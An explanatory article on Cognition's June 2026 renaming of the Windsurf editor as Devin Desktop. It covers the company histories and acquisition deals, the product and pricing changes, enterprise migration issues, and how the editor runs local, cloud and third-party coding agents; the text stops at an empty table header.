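# Cognition's renaming of Windsurf as Devin Desktop, and the deals that led to it

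## Windsurf, Devin and coding agents

Devin Desktop is a program for writing software with the help of AI. It was called Windsurf until June 2, 2026, when its owner, the San Francisco company Cognition, renamed it after Devin, the AI software engineer that Cognition is better known for. Cognition had bought Windsurf in July 2025, a few days after OpenAI's $3 billion agreement to buy it lapsed and Google paid about $2.4 billion to license its technology and hire its founders.

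Windsurf is an integrated development environment (IDE), a program in which developers write, run and debug code. An IDE combines several tools in one window, including a text editor, a list of the project's files, a command line, and a debugger, which pauses a running program so the developer can inspect it. Cognition's *Devin Desktop FAQ* describes the renamed product as the same IDE and editor under the Devin brand.

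### One failing test, three kinds of help

People use the phrase "AI coding tool" for tools that work in different ways, and a small task can show the differences. Suppose an online shop's code has a function that adds up the prices in a basket. The code also has a test, a short piece of code that calls the function with two items, at $10 and $20, and checks that the answer is $30. The function stops one item too early and returns $10, so the test fails.

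With code completion, the developer still does most of the work. To fix a bug, the developer reads the error message, finds the faulty line and starts to retype it. The tool predicts the rest and displays it in grey, and the developer accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, began by offering suggestions that programmers could accept or ignore, as Shao (2026) recalls in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*.

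A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task in several steps, editing files and running commands itself. A local agent does this on the developer's machine. For example, the developer might type "make this test pass" into a panel beside the code. The agent runs the test, reads the error, searches the project for the relevant function, corrects it and runs the test again. If the test still fails, the agent repeats the process. Meanwhile, the developer can watch the edits, undo one or take over.

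A cloud agent goes through the same loop on a remote machine, with its own copy of the code, and can continue when the developer's computer is off. The developer sends it the task in a message and turns to other work. The agent returns a finished change, normally as a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase. Colleagues read and comment on the pull request before they merge it into the main version or reject it. For the shop's basket, it would contain one altered line. For larger jobs, it may include changes to dozens of files.

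The two sorts of agent differ in where they run and when a human looks at the work, though they may use the same AI. Cognition now sells Devin in both forms and promises the "same agent, same context" wherever the customer runs it (*Windsurf is now Devin Desktop*, 2026).

In an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2023), Varun Mohan, one of Windsurf's two founders, explained why developers might choose code completion over an agent that does the whole job. He judged AI products by their speed, their quality and their "correctability", meaning how quickly the user can fix a wrong output. A developer can dismiss a bad completion by pressing the escape key. A bad pull request is much harder to correct, because if the model has changed ten files and a couple of them are wrong, the developer has to work out which. Mohan thought that a tool that only partly succeeded would lose developers'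 trust, even if it saved them some effort.

The other obstacle was the size of codebases. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones, and it can take in only a limited number at once. Mohan put the limit at 32,000 tokens, or about four files of code, while a large codebase has tens of thousands of files. He concluded that models were "quite far" from writing entire pull requests. This was a reasonable view in August 2023, but it was soon out of date. Seven months later Cognition was demonstrating a product meant to do much of what Mohan had thought was still far off. The Devin Bots that Shao describes, which Cognition launched in November 2026, manage teams of agents on one project for days or weeks. Tokens still matter because model makers usually charge by the token, so an agent that reads half the project before it corrects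 one loop runs up a larger bill than an agent that goes straight to the function.

### From Exafunction to Windsurf

Before making coding tools, Windsurf's makers ran a business that helped companies get more work out of GPUs, the expensive chips on which AI models run. Mohan and Douglas Chen, who had met in middle school and later studied together at MIT, founded the company, then called Exafunction, in June 2021, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of startups. Mohan had led work on deep-learning infrastructure at Nuro, a maker of driverless delivery vehicles, and Chen had built software tools for virtual reality headsets at Meta. Mohan told Software Engineering Daily that Exafunction came to manage more than 10,000 GPUs for driverless-vehicle and robotics companies.

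In 2022 the founders changed course because they had come to believe that general-purpose generative models would take over most of the work that companies then gave to specially trained ones, and would become valuable soonest in coding. Exafunction already knew how to run models cheaply, so it could afford to give a coding tool away. It released Codeium, an extension (an add-on that works inside an existing IDE) that completed code. The announcement, *Codeium Beta Launch*, now on Cognition's site, offered it as a free code generation tool. The post is undated, but Contrary Research places the launch in October 2022. Cognition has put its own name on this and other early Windsurf posts, though it had no part in the company when they first appeared.

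Mohan told Software Engineering Daily that Codeium began 2023 with around 1,000 users and had hundreds of thousands of daily users by August. Much of its appeal was that it worked inside whatever editor a developer already used. Mohan stressed that developers do not readily switch IDEs, and said the aim was to improve the editors they had.

Fifteen months later the company released its own editor. It reversed course because an extension could not do everything the developers wanted from their new agent, Cascade, according to the launch post of November 13, 2024, *Windsurf Launch*, also on Cognition's site. Rather than build an editor from scratch, they "forked" Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's popular editor, meaning they copied its public source code and developed the copy separately. Devin Desktop is still built on that codebase, as Real Python's *Devin Desktop* confirms.

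Cascade was a local agent in the sense above. It could edit and add files, search the project and run code. It also kept track of what the developer did by hand, so they could write a delicate part alone and then return to the agent without explaining what had changed. The launch post made large claims for this, using terms such as "mind-meld", but the feature addressed a real problem. Copilots involved the developer at every step, which kept them to short tasks. Agents took on longer tasks but left the developer to review the result afterwards, by which time the developer's own work might have moved on. Cascade was an attempt to handle longer tasks while keeping the agent and the developer working together.

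In April 2025 Codeium renamed itself Windsurf, after its editor, and its old extensions became the Windsurf Plugin, according to Cognition's *Changelist* (2025), a monthly list of product changes. The renaming announcement, *The Next Chapter*, gives the reason that most users already called the company Windsurf. In July 2025 SiliconANGLE, in *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025), still gave the company's legal name as Exafunction Inc. Some press accounts leave out the company's first stage, before it was called Codeium; Garfinkle (2025), in *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*, says it started as Codeium.

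### Devin and its early reception

Devin, by contrast, started as a cloud agent, and Cognition had no IDE when it introduced Devin. Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan, three former programming contest champions, founded Cognition in 2023, according to *260亿美元，“全华班”撑起全球AI编程估值最高公司* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) gives the year as 2024. Wu's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, dated March 12, 2024, presented an agent that would take a task in ordinary language and complete it alone. Devin had a command line, a code editor and a web browser inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where its mistakes could do little harm.

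Wu backed the presentation with a score on SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can resolve real issues from open-source projects. Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of the dataset. The best earlier system had resolved 1.96%, or 4.80% when told which files to edit. This was a large advance, but Devin still failed on about six issues in seven, which the phrase "AI software engineer" did little to convey.

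One of Cognition's videos appeared to show Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a veteran developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, objected that Devin had not done the advertised task and had itself made some of the errors it fixed. The person who posted the job later supported Brown, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024, at $500 a month.

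The best-known outside test followed in January 2025. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, gave it 20 tasks from their own work at Answer.AI, a research lab. Devin completed 3, failed at 14 and left 3 inconclusive. TweakTown's 85% failure rate includes the inconclusive tasks; counting only the 14 clear failures gives 70%. One success was moving data from the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet, which took about an hour and only a few minutes of human attention. Devin completed none of the nine tasks that involved existing code. In one of these, a team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, gave up, and wrote it unaided in about 90 minutes. On another occasion, Devin spent more than a day trying to do something that a hosting service did not support.

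The testers were most troubled that they could find no pattern in which tasks would work. They also ran into the correctability problem Mohan had worried about, since sorting out a wrong result took more work than a right one saved. Twenty tasks from one team is a small sample, and three of the failures involved nbdev, a fairly uncommon tool for writing software in notebooks, so another team might have had better results. Still, the three testers preferred editors in which the developer steers, such as Windsurf's rival Cursor.

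The test measured a version of Devin that is now nearly two years old and ran on models that were superseded long ago. Huxiu reports that Cognition cut the entry price to $20 a month in April 2025. Shao cites Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, as saying in October 2026 that 14,000 of the bank's engineers used Devin. That figure doesn't measure how often Devin succeeds, but so many engineers would be unlikely to use a tool that failed at most of the tasks they gave it.

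The early trouble helps explain why Cognition wanted an editor. Jeff Wang, who took charge of Windsurf when its founders left for Google, set out the idea in a July 2025 note to staff, which he published in *The Next Chapter*. He wrote that engineers would plan a task in Windsurf, delegate pieces of it to several Devins, and do the hardest parts themselves in the editor.

### Terms from the deals

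Companies commonly buy one another in two stages. They start with a letter of intent, which outlines the planned purchase but usually doesn't oblige either side to complete it. An exclusivity clause in the letter is often binding, however, and bars the seller from negotiating with anyone else for a set period. The companies then sign a definitive agreement, the binding contract for the purchase, after which they can withdraw only on grounds the contract allows. Cognition signed a definitive agreement for Windsurf, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition* and Cognition's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2025). OpenAI never completed its purchase. Its exclusivity period expired, as a spokesperson confirmed to Garfinkle's magazine, *Fortune*, and Windsurf was then free to negotiate with other buyers.

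Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $10 million in a month can announce a run rate of $120 million, whatever it earned in the previous eleven months. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is a run rate that counts only subscriptions. Cognition put its own run rate at almost $900 million on September 8, 2026, up from $492 million in May, and announced that it had passed $1 billion by the end of the month. Huxiu cautioned that the May figure was not confirmed full-year revenue. That caution applies even more to the later figures, because a company whose run rate nearly doubles in four months must have taken in much less over the past year than its run rate.

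### Names and owners, 2021 to 2026

Windsurf 2.0, which Product Hunt's *Windsurf* page dates to April 16, 2026, first put Devin inside the editor, so the products had begun to merge before Windsurf was renamed. In a farewell to the Windsurf name that Messina reposted in *RIP Windsurf*, Wang remembered Codeium as lasting about as long as Windsurf, under a year and a half, but by the dates below it lasted two and a half years.

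| Date | Event | Owner of the editor or its forerunner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Mohan and Chen found Exafunction | Exafunction | Contrary Research |
| October 2022 | Exafunction launches Codeium | Exafunction | Contrary Research |
| March 12, 2024 | Cognition presents Devin | Exafunction | Wu |
| November 13, 2024 | Codeium launches the Windsurf Editor | Exafunction, trading as Codeium | Cognition |
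| December 2024 | Devin goes on general sale | Exafunction, trading as Codeium | TweakTown |
| April 2025 | Codeium takes the name Windsurf | Exafunction, trading as Windsurf | Cognition |
| May 2025 | OpenAI enters its $3 billion agreement | Exafunction, trading as Windsurf | Garfinkle |
| July 11, 2025 | News breaks that the agreement has lapsed and that Google has a license and is hiring the founders | Exafunction, trading as Windsurf | Garfinkle |
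| July 14, 2025 | Cognition announces its purchase of Windsurf | Passing to Cognition | SiliconANGLE |
| April 16, 2026 | Windsurf 2.0 appears, with Devin inside it | Cognition | Product Hunt |
| June 2, 2026 | Windsurf becomes Devin Desktop | Cognition | Cognition |
| September 8, 2026 | Cognition announces over $2 billion in new funding, at a $48 billion valuation | Cognition | Cognition |
| November 17, 2026 | Cognition launches Devin Bots | Cognition | Shao |
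| December 2026 | The editor's name is still Devin Desktop | Cognition, still independent | |

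## What the June 2026 rename changed

On June 2, 2026, Cognition renamed Windsurf as Devin Desktop and changed the program itself. By default, it now opened on the Agent Command Center, a board that lists every local and cloud agent by status, instead of the code editor. Devin Local replaced Cascade as the main local agent, though people could keep using Cascade for a while.

The table sorts the changes that Cognition announced that day or explained in its FAQ.

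| Change on June 2 | Kind | What became of the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf becomes Devin Desktop | Label | The old name survives in some folders, web addresses and a plugin |
| The application file becomes "Devin" | Label | The update replaces it |
| New folders hold settings, extensions and rules | Label | Devin Desktop still reads the old ones |
| The terminal command `surf` becomes `devin-desktop` | Label | `surf` still works |
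| Documentation and changelog move to Devin's site | Label | None of the content changes |
| The Agent Command Center becomes the opening view | Default | The editor remains, one switch away |
| Devin Local succeeds Cascade | Component | Cascade stays until September |
| Agents from other makers can run in the editor | Component | There was no old version |

The last row lists a new feature that replaced nothing. Cognition added support for the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), an open standard that lets a coding agent from one maker run inside an editor from another, so customers can switch agents without changing editors.

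### What Windsurf 2.0 already had

Much of what Cognition presented in June had already been in the product for seven weeks. Cognition's *Windsurf 2.0* (2026), dated April 15, introduced the Agent Command Center, access to Devin inside the editor, and Spaces. A Space holds the agent sessions, pull requests, files and background information for one project. In Cognition's example, a redesign of an app's onboarding, one local session tries out the interface while two cloud sessions change the underlying code and write tests. Any session added later starts with the information already in the Space.

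The case for the board was that the best engineers had begun running dozens of agents at once and were now limited by their own attention. They needed to see which agents were busy, which were stuck and which had work ready for review. Cognition's companion post, *Devin in Windsurf* (2026), divided the work much as Jeff Wang had in the July 2025 note to staff, but also assigned testing and deployment to Devin.

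Cognition wrote in April that the board "doesn't replace the IDE", and that was still true in June. But the board, which in April had been an extra screen in Windsurf that developers could ignore, was now what they saw when they opened the program. The June announcement also presented Spaces as if they were new, but Cognition's FAQ more accurately told people on Windsurf 2.0 that they were already using what would become Devin Desktop. For them, the main changes were the name, the opening view, Devin Local and ACP.

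### Why Cognition did it

Cognition said it chose the name because it wanted one brand for four products: Devin Cloud, Devin Desktop, Devin CLI (the agent in a command line) and Devin Review, which checks proposed changes to code. In the farewell that Messina reposted, Wang added that a single name would let the company focus. Wang had got a new email address every year as the company changed names, and thought that most AI products last about a year before their makers have to overhaul them. On the same day, Wang stopped being chief executive of Windsurf and became Cognition's president of new enterprise, which left Windsurf without its own head.

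Cognition changed the opening view because of how it expected developers to work. In *Devin Desktop and the multi-agent future of software engineering*, Wu and Wang (2026) wrote that the job was shifting towards managing agents, and that the best engineers they knew already worked this way. In the FAQ, Cognition predicted that developers would spend more than 90% of their days in Devin Desktop.

The 90% figure is an expectation, and Cognition published no usage data to support it. It is also weaker evidence for the board than it may seem, because Devin Desktop contains a full editor, and a developer who wrote code by hand all day and never looked at the board would still count towards the 90%. Wu and Wang argued that the editor still matters, since some work starts locally and some needs a person to inspect the code and make the final edit.

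Cognition's later changes suggest that many customers wanted to keep the two views apart. An August 21 release added a setting to put the board in a separate window and made switching between the board and the editor much faster (Cognition, 2026). In October, Cognition rebuilt the agent window to match Devin's web app. It has also kept fixing faults in the editor view, probably because more than a few customers still work there.

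### Whether only the name changed

In the FAQ, Cognition answered the question of whether users would lose access to anything by writing, "Only the name and branding are changing." As a statement about access, that was nearly true on June 2. Plans, extensions and the whole editor carried over, and Cascade also remained for the time being.

It was wrong as a description of the update, and other answers in the same FAQ contradict it. In them, Cognition says that the Agent Command Center will be the primary view and that Cascade will be available only until some time in July. Anyone who disliked the new view could switch back to the editor, so that change was minor. Cascade's retirement mattered much more, because Devin Local lacked some of what Cascade could do and Cognition had also promised that nothing was "getting removed".

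Cognition's documentation page *Devin Local Agent* lists the Cascade features that Devin Local lacks. Devin Local has no memories, which were notes that Cascade carried from one session to the next, and no workflows, which were saved sequences of steps for repetitive jobs such as deploying a service. It also cannot publish an app straight from the editor, and it has no Arena mode for comparing models. Devin Local does have some abilities that Cascade never had, including subagents, which take on parts of a task. Cognition says Devin Local also uses up to 30% fewer tokens.

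Cognition advises people to turn their memories and workflows into skills, which are reusable sets of instructions. A Cascade workflow ran only when a user typed its name, according to Cognition's documentation, but Devin Local can start a skill by itself when the skill seems relevant. This is convenient for a procedure that formats code, but a team that converts its procedure for releasing software to customers should check what can trigger it.

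In December, long after Cascade was gone, the FAQ still had the sentence about name and branding. The same answer now ends with a pointer to information on how rules and skills replace memories and workflows.

### When Cascade ended, and for whom

In June, Cognition gave two end dates for Cascade, "through July 1st" in the announcement and "through July" in the FAQ. Some users took the earlier date as firm. Creeta titled a post on the developer site DEV Community *Windsurf is Devin Desktop now. Cascade has 27 days left*.

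Cascade lasted past both dates. Cognition did not release a guided wizard for migrating users off it until July 29, according to Releasebot's compilation *Devin Desktop Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The wizard converted hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work), workflows and memories, and let users choose which items to convert.

Enterprise customers were the first to lose Cascade by default. Cognition's *Recent Updates* (2026) records that on July 31 their administrators received a setting to allow Cascade everywhere, allow it only in the plugin for JetBrains editors, or disable it. On August 7 Cognition made "disabled" the default for enterprise plans. People on other plans kept Cascade until September 8, when version 3.9.19 removed it from Devin Desktop for everyone. That was 14 weeks after the rename and almost ten weeks after July 1. Two days later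 Cognition removed some of the leftover buttons and commands, including those for workflows and for publishing apps.

According to Cognition's documentation, Devin Local was still off by default on enterprise plans in October, and an administrator had to turn it on. If that was accurate, a company whose administrator left both agents' settings unchanged could have had no local agent from Cognition. By December, Cognition had made Devin Local the default for enterprises too.

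Users lost access to old conversations in stages. The September release prompted them to continue those conversations in Devin Local, and in October they could still read them in the program's history. By November Devin Desktop no longer opened them, and links to shared Cascade conversations had stopped working. By December users could not download an older version to open them either, because Cognition had withdrawn the installers, despite promising in June that customers could continue to download previous Windsurf releases.

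### What stayed the same

Existing plans continued, and Cognition copied users' settings and extensions to the new program. It charged for use of Devin Local in the same way as for Cascade. Developers could ignore Devin's cloud agent and work only with local agents.

Devin Desktop also still reads old rule files, the text files in which a team writes standing instructions for its agents, such as which testing library to use. It accepts the old `.windsurfrules` file and `.windsurf/rules/` folder alongside the new `.devin/rules/` folder. Some user settings are still stored in a `.codeium` folder, so one computer can hold folders from all three brands. Updates still come from servers with Windsurf and Codeium addresses.

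The Windsurf plugin for JetBrains editors, a rival family of IDEs, kept its name. Cognition said in June that the plugin would continue to work as expected. By December it had put the plugin into maintenance mode, warned that newer JetBrains releases could break it, and recommended that users connect to Devin through ACP. The terms of the Teams plan, for small companies, also changed. In June a member needed a full seat, which included $40 of usage a month, to use Devin Desktop. By December every member could use the program and draw on the team's shared credits.

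### The Pro price

The price increase that some users associate with the rename came about 11 weeks earlier, on March 19, 2026, when the Pro plan for individuals rose to $20 a month. The plan had cost $15 a month for 500 prompt credits, according to Cognition's *An Update to Our Pricing*, an undated post from the Windsurf years. Cognition let existing Pro and Teams subscribers keep their old price indefinitely, but not their old credits, according to its *Introducing our new Windsurf pricing plans*.

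Each of those credits covered one message, whether it was a quick question or a job that made the agent call a model dozens of times. Cognition found that users hesitated to ask small questions and crammed several requests into one message, so it replaced credits with daily and weekly allowances that heavier work uses up faster. Cognition estimated that Pro users could send 7 to 27 messages a day to the most expensive models, or 47 to 190 to the lightest. Beyond that, they could buy extra usage at the rates model makers charge.

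The March post explains all this without mentioning a new brand. Cognition did not change prices when it renamed Windsurf on June 2, so someone who subscribed in April paid the same in July. Amplifying, which ranks coding agents, still listed Pro as starting at $20 on September 25.

The new allowances still annoyed people. In the Product Hunt post *Windsurf drops credit-based pricing for "industry standard" quotas; users revolt*, Messina objected that Cognition had replaced an intuitive system with a less precise one. The objection has some force, because a subscriber with 500 credits knew exactly how many messages were left, whereas 7 to 27 messages a day is a wide range to plan around.

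### A firm with 500 machines

Companies had more to do than individuals, and most of that work came from the new name. Suppose a firm has Windsurf on 500 machines, and its security policy allows only applications on an approved list, which includes "Windsurf". On June 2, a regular online update renames the program to `Devin.app` on a Mac, `Devin.exe` on Windows and `devin` on Linux. Because the new name isn't on the list, the security software may flag the program or block it. In the worst case, 500 developers have no editor, even though the firm has approved the product and paid for it.

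Cognition called this the most important item for IT and security teams. It asked them to approve "Devin" before June 2 and offered administrators an early build in the preceding week. It also warned that different people often manage the approved list and the editor, so a notice sent to one group might not reach the other.

The firm therefore needs to add Devin to the approved list before it does the other checks, because the program may not start otherwise.

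The rename also changed file paths. On Windows, for example, settings move from the `Windsurf` folder to `Devin`, and extensions move from `.windsurf/extensions` to `.devin/extensions`. If the firm restricts where programs may write, it has to permit the new folders and keep the old ones readable. In June, Cognition wrote that Devin Desktop would copy everything across when it first ran. By December, the program was asking each user whether to migrate from Windsurf or start fresh, and it copied nothing if a Devin data folder already existed. An administrator who had created that folder on all 500 machines to prepare for the migration would therefore have prevented the files from being copied.

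In June, Cognition required no changes to network rules and only suggested allowing the new documentation address. The December version of the FAQ also says no changes are necessary, but its list of addresses that every customer needs includes one on Devin's domain that was not on the June list, so firms that checked their rules in June should check them again.

In each project, Devin Desktop gives agent rules in the new `.devin/rules/` folder precedence over those in `.windsurf/rules/`. If the old folder has a rule to indent code with tabs and the new one has a rule to use spaces, the new rule should apply. The single file `.windsurfrules` has no equivalent under the Devin name, so Devin Desktop ignores it if a developer renames it `.devinrules`.

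Company-wide rules are riskier. A firm can put them in a system folder that ordinary users cannot change, and this folder has an old Windsurf version and a new Devin version. While Cascade still ran workflows, Devin Desktop checked the old folder for them only if the new one did not exist. If a firm had 12 workflows in the old folder and put a 13th in the new one, Devin Desktop would have found only the 13th.

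Devin Local had a more serious fault. Until December 2, it read only the old system folder and ignored company-wide rules altogether, according to Releasebot's *Windsurf Release Notes* (2026). The release note does not include the date the fault began. If it already existed when Cascade disappeared in September, the only local agent Cognition offered in Devin Desktop ignored customers' company-wide rules for 12 weeks. Our firm might have written "never put passwords in code" in the proper folder and assumed every agent was following it.

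The shell command for opening a file from the terminal is now `devin-desktop` instead of `surf`. The old command still ships with the program, so existing scripts can keep using it. The most likely mistake is typing `devin`, which starts the command-line agent.

The last things to update are the scripts and policies that depended on Cascade. The firm has to rewrite its workflows as skills. It should also review its security settings, because some of them do not carry over. If it had barred Cascade from using any tools, it needs to write an equivalent policy for Devin Local. Its lists of permitted and forbidden terminal commands still apply as a fallback until it writes new ones.

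Cognition still records Devin Local's activity under `cascade_runs`, `cascade_tool_usage` and `cascade_lines`, so replacing every instance of "cascade" in a company's usage-reporting scripts would break them. However, the share of suggested lines that developers accept is no longer meaningful. Devin Local makes an edit only after the user approves it, so Cognition counts suggested and accepted lines as equal. The acceptance rate would therefore jump to 100% on the day of the switch to Devin Local, without any improvement in the agent.

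The firm's software inventory may also have lagged behind. Many companies use Flexera's catalogue to identify the programs on their machines, and Flexera scheduled its own change from "Windsurf Editor" to "Devin Desktop" for August 24 to 28, about 12 weeks after the rename. In its *Product Name Update*, Flexera classed this as a moderate change that could adversely affect some customers, and told those who rely on its product names or ID numbers to adjust their reports.

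### Faults and reactions

Several of the faults that Cognition fixed after June affected corporate users. On August 1 it repaired sign-in on Windows for companies that inspect encrypted traffic, where Devin Desktop had stopped loading the certificates it needed. On October 24 it restored Devin Local for people whose employers had not given them permission to use Devin's cloud agent. On November 18 it fixed a similar error, in which people who had access to the desktop program but not the command-line one could not sign in to Devin Local.

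The October and November faults seem to result from combining the products. While Windsurf and Devin were separate, permission to use one didn't affect access to the other. Devin Local runs on the same underlying program as Devin CLI, so a permission check meant for one product could lock people out of another. Cognition hasn't given a cause for either fault, and any editor that changes this quickly will have some bugs like these.

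On Windows, cancelling a blocked update could damage the installed program until a release in late November. The updater now prepares the new version in a separate folder before replacing any files. An earlier November release stopped updates from leaving an old copy of `Devin.exe` behind.

There is little evidence of how ordinary users took the new name. Messina, who still used Windsurf and loved it "despite all the handwringing about pricing", called June 2 a sad day. Of the two people who replied, one congratulated Wang and praised the plan to admit other companies' agents, and the other found the idea of a one-year product life scary. The thread had 111 views, so it can't represent Windsurf's users in general. In December 2026, Releasebot was still filing new Devin Desktop releases under "Windsurf".

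## How Devin Desktop runs agents from several makers

When Cognition made the Agent Command Center the opening view in June 2026, it also added support for agents from other companies. In the launch post, Cognition named OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Anthropic's Claude Agent and the open-source OpenCode. Customers could also connect their own agents. In the same post, an engineer at Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, said Harvey was using this to bring its in-house agent, Spectre, to every engineer's laptop.

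### One morning with three agents

A developer at the online shop with the faulty basket might have three jobs to do one morning. The first is to move the shop to a new database library, which means changing about 300 files. The second is to deal with a customer's complaint that the total is wrong when they enter two discount codes. The third is to split the checkout function, which has grown too long, into two.

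The migration will take hours, so the developer gives it to Devin in the cloud, where the session continues when the laptop is shut. They describe the job in a new session and choose where to run it, which since September has meant Local, Worktree or Cloud, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes. Local agents stop even when Devin Desktop restarts to install an update, though since August the program has shown a warning with the number of agents it will interrupt.

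The developer gives the discount bug to Claude Agent, because they already pay Anthropic for it and like how it handles bugs. Devin Desktop doesn't download outside agents, so before using Claude Agent for the first time, the developer has to install it, switch it on in the settings and usually sign in to it separately. Cognition warns that its privacy policy and legal terms don't apply to outside agents, and that the agent's maker bills the customer directly. On Enterprise plans, outside agents are off until an administrator asks Cognition to enable them.

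The developer gives the checkout function to Devin Local and runs that agent in a worktree, a second working copy of the project that shares the project's history. Claude Agent is already editing the main copy, and two agents working in the same files could undo each other's changes. Until an August 10 release, Devin Desktop could fail to create a new worktree and run the agent in the main copy without warning. It now shows the error.

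At launch, the developer would have seen these jobs as three cards on a Kanban board, which has a column for each stage of work. Cognition's June documentation page, *Agent Command Center*, explains that the columns separate work in progress, work that needs attention and finished work. *Test de Devin Desktop (ex Windsurf)* (2026), from the French news site Journal du Net, gives the column names as running, blocked and ready.

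All three cards start under "running". After ten minutes, Claude Agent needs permission to run the shop's tests, so its card moves to "blocked". The developer approves the command and the card moves back. Then Devin Local finishes, and its card moves to "ready". The developer reads the changes and clicks Merge, which brings them from the worktree into the main copy. The migration stays under "running" until the afternoon, when Devin opens a pull request for the developer's colleagues to review. A card under "ready" only means the agent has stopped and a person should look at the result, which may still be wrong.

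The board saves time only if the developer looks at it. Devin Desktop can send a notification when an agent finishes or needs an answer, but this setting is off by default. A developer working on something else could come back after an hour to find that Claude Agent had spent 50 minutes waiting for permission to run a test.

Since the October 23 redesign, the window has shown a sidebar of sessions and up to eight sessions side by side. Cognition's November documentation says users can filter, sort and group the sidebar, and no longer mentions columns. On November 16, Cognition (2026) also replaced the "Archive" command with "Mark done", which moves a session to the developer's Done folder while the agent keeps working for anyone else who follows it.

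The same redesign changed how developers check an agent's edits. Devin Desktop used to highlight each edit in the file and show buttons to accept or reject it, a feature Cognition calls diff zones. Diff zones have been off by default since October 23, and edits go straight into the files. Developers can review them afterwards in a Changes tab, which has an option to show only what has changed since they last looked. This suits someone supervising several agents, who can't watch every edit, but it also makes skipping the check altogether easier.

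### What agents in a Space share

The discount bug and the checkout function involve the same code, so the developer might put both sessions in one Space. According to the launch post, outside agents run inside Spaces and share context with the other agents there. Claude Agent could then take into account that Devin Local is splitting the checkout function, and avoid fixing code that is about to move. The migration would be better in its own Space, since changes to 300 database files would mostly distract an agent looking for the discount bug.

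Cognition did not explain in the post how much of a Space reaches an outside agent, or in what form. This matters to companies because Cognition's privacy terms cover only its own agents. If a file from the Space goes to Claude Agent, Anthropic's terms govern what happens to it. Devin Desktop can also share information that nobody has attached. Since August 21, two settings have controlled whether it shares the developer's terminal activity and manual edits with agents that connect through ACP. Both are on by default, so anyone who handles customer data in the terminal has reason to check them before switching on an outside agent.

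Developers can share context between agents by putting sessions in a Space, but sharing with people is a separate feature. To show a colleague what Devin Local did, a developer chooses "Share conversation", which uploads a transcript without secrets or system prompts and returns a link. Everyone in the company's account can open the link, and that may be many more people than the developer's team.

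Spaces have become less prominent since June. Sessions that belong to a Space now appear in the sidebar under a parent session, and Cognition's November page on the Agent Command Center doesn't mention Spaces.

### Devin Local

Devin Local is a harness, a program that sends relevant text to a language model, runs the commands the model generates and returns the results to it. Cognition wrote it from scratch in Rust, a programming language known for fast and reliable programs. Rust can make the agent start faster or use less memory, but it has little effect on the quality of the code the agent writes, which depends much more on the model and on what the harness sends to it.

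According to JDN, Cascade worked through a task one step at a time in a single context window, the text that a model can take in at once. Devin Local can start subagents for parts of the task. For example, one might search for every place that calls the checkout function while another reads the tests. Cognition says subagents have the main agent's tools and its knowledge of the codebase, but each has a separate conversation. This means the main agent doesn't have to keep every search result in its context. Users can define subagents in text files, and since August they have been able to stop one without cancelling the rest of the job. In December, subagents still depended on a switch marked "Preview".

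Permission rules and a sandbox limit what Devin Local can do. Each rule allows an action, forbids it or makes the agent ask first. The rules cover reading and writing files, running commands, fetching web pages and using outside tools, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides the others. In the sandbox, the computer's operating system enforces limits on access to files and network addresses.

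The sandbox matters because a permitted command can do things that nobody foresaw. The developer might let Devin Local run the shop's tests without knowing that one of them reads the file with the payment keys. If a rule forbids reading that file and the sandbox is on, the operating system hides the file from the test as well. The sandbox works only when someone has enabled it, though companies can require it for all their staff. The permission rules also had a gap until August 1, when Cognition stopped Devin Local from writing through symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Before that, a developer could approve an edit to one file and the agent could end up changing another.

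These controls apply to Devin Local. Outside agents get most of their settings from their own configuration files, so a firm that blocks Devin Local from reading its keys should write the same rule for Claude Agent.

By December, Cognition's documentation no longer listed the Cascade features that Devin Local lacks, though the company was still telling customers to use rules and skills in place of memories and workflows. The documentation does still list company controls that Devin Local lacks, including one that kept Cascade's tools inside the open project. Devin Local stays inside the project by default, but administrators have to write permission rules to guarantee this.

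### Two readings of "30% more token efficient"

Cognition announced that Devin Local was "up to 30% more token efficient" than Cascade. This could mean that Devin Local uses 30% fewer tokens for the same work, or that it does 30% more work with each token. If a task took Cascade 1,000,000 tokens, the two readings give:

- 30% fewer tokens: 1,000,000 × 0.7 = 700,000
- 30% more work per token: 1,000,000 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 769,000

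In the October documentation, Cognition settled on the larger saving. It claims that most tasks "take up to 30% fewer tokens than Cascade" for the same result. This is a weak promise, because "up to" also covers a task that takes 2% fewer tokens or exactly as many.

It is also unclear which tokens Cognition counted. It credits much of the saving to prompt caching. An agent normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, and caching lets the model maker reuse its work on the part that hasn't changed, usually at a much lower price. Caching reduces the bill but not the number of tokens sent. Cognition may have counted only full-price tokens, or Devin Local may also send less text. The difference would matter to a customer with a fixed monthly allowance.

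Cognition did not publish a test with the 30% figure, and neither the launch post nor the documentation describes the tasks, models or number of runs behind it. By December the figure was gone from the documentation, where Cognition now promises only that most tasks use fewer tokens. Since Cascade is no longer available, customers can't compare the two agents on the same task. The 30% is best treated as Cognition's estimate of a good case.

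### The Agent Client Protocol, message by message

Zed Industries, which makes the code editor Zed, created ACP in August 2025. Without a common standard, making twenty agents work in each of ten editors would take 200 separate connections. ACP reduces that to 30, because each editor and each agent needs only one.

An agent on the developer's machine usually runs as a subprocess, a program that the editor starts and exchanges messages with. The table shows the messages sent for the discount bug under version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol.

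| Message | Sender | What happens |
|---|---|---|
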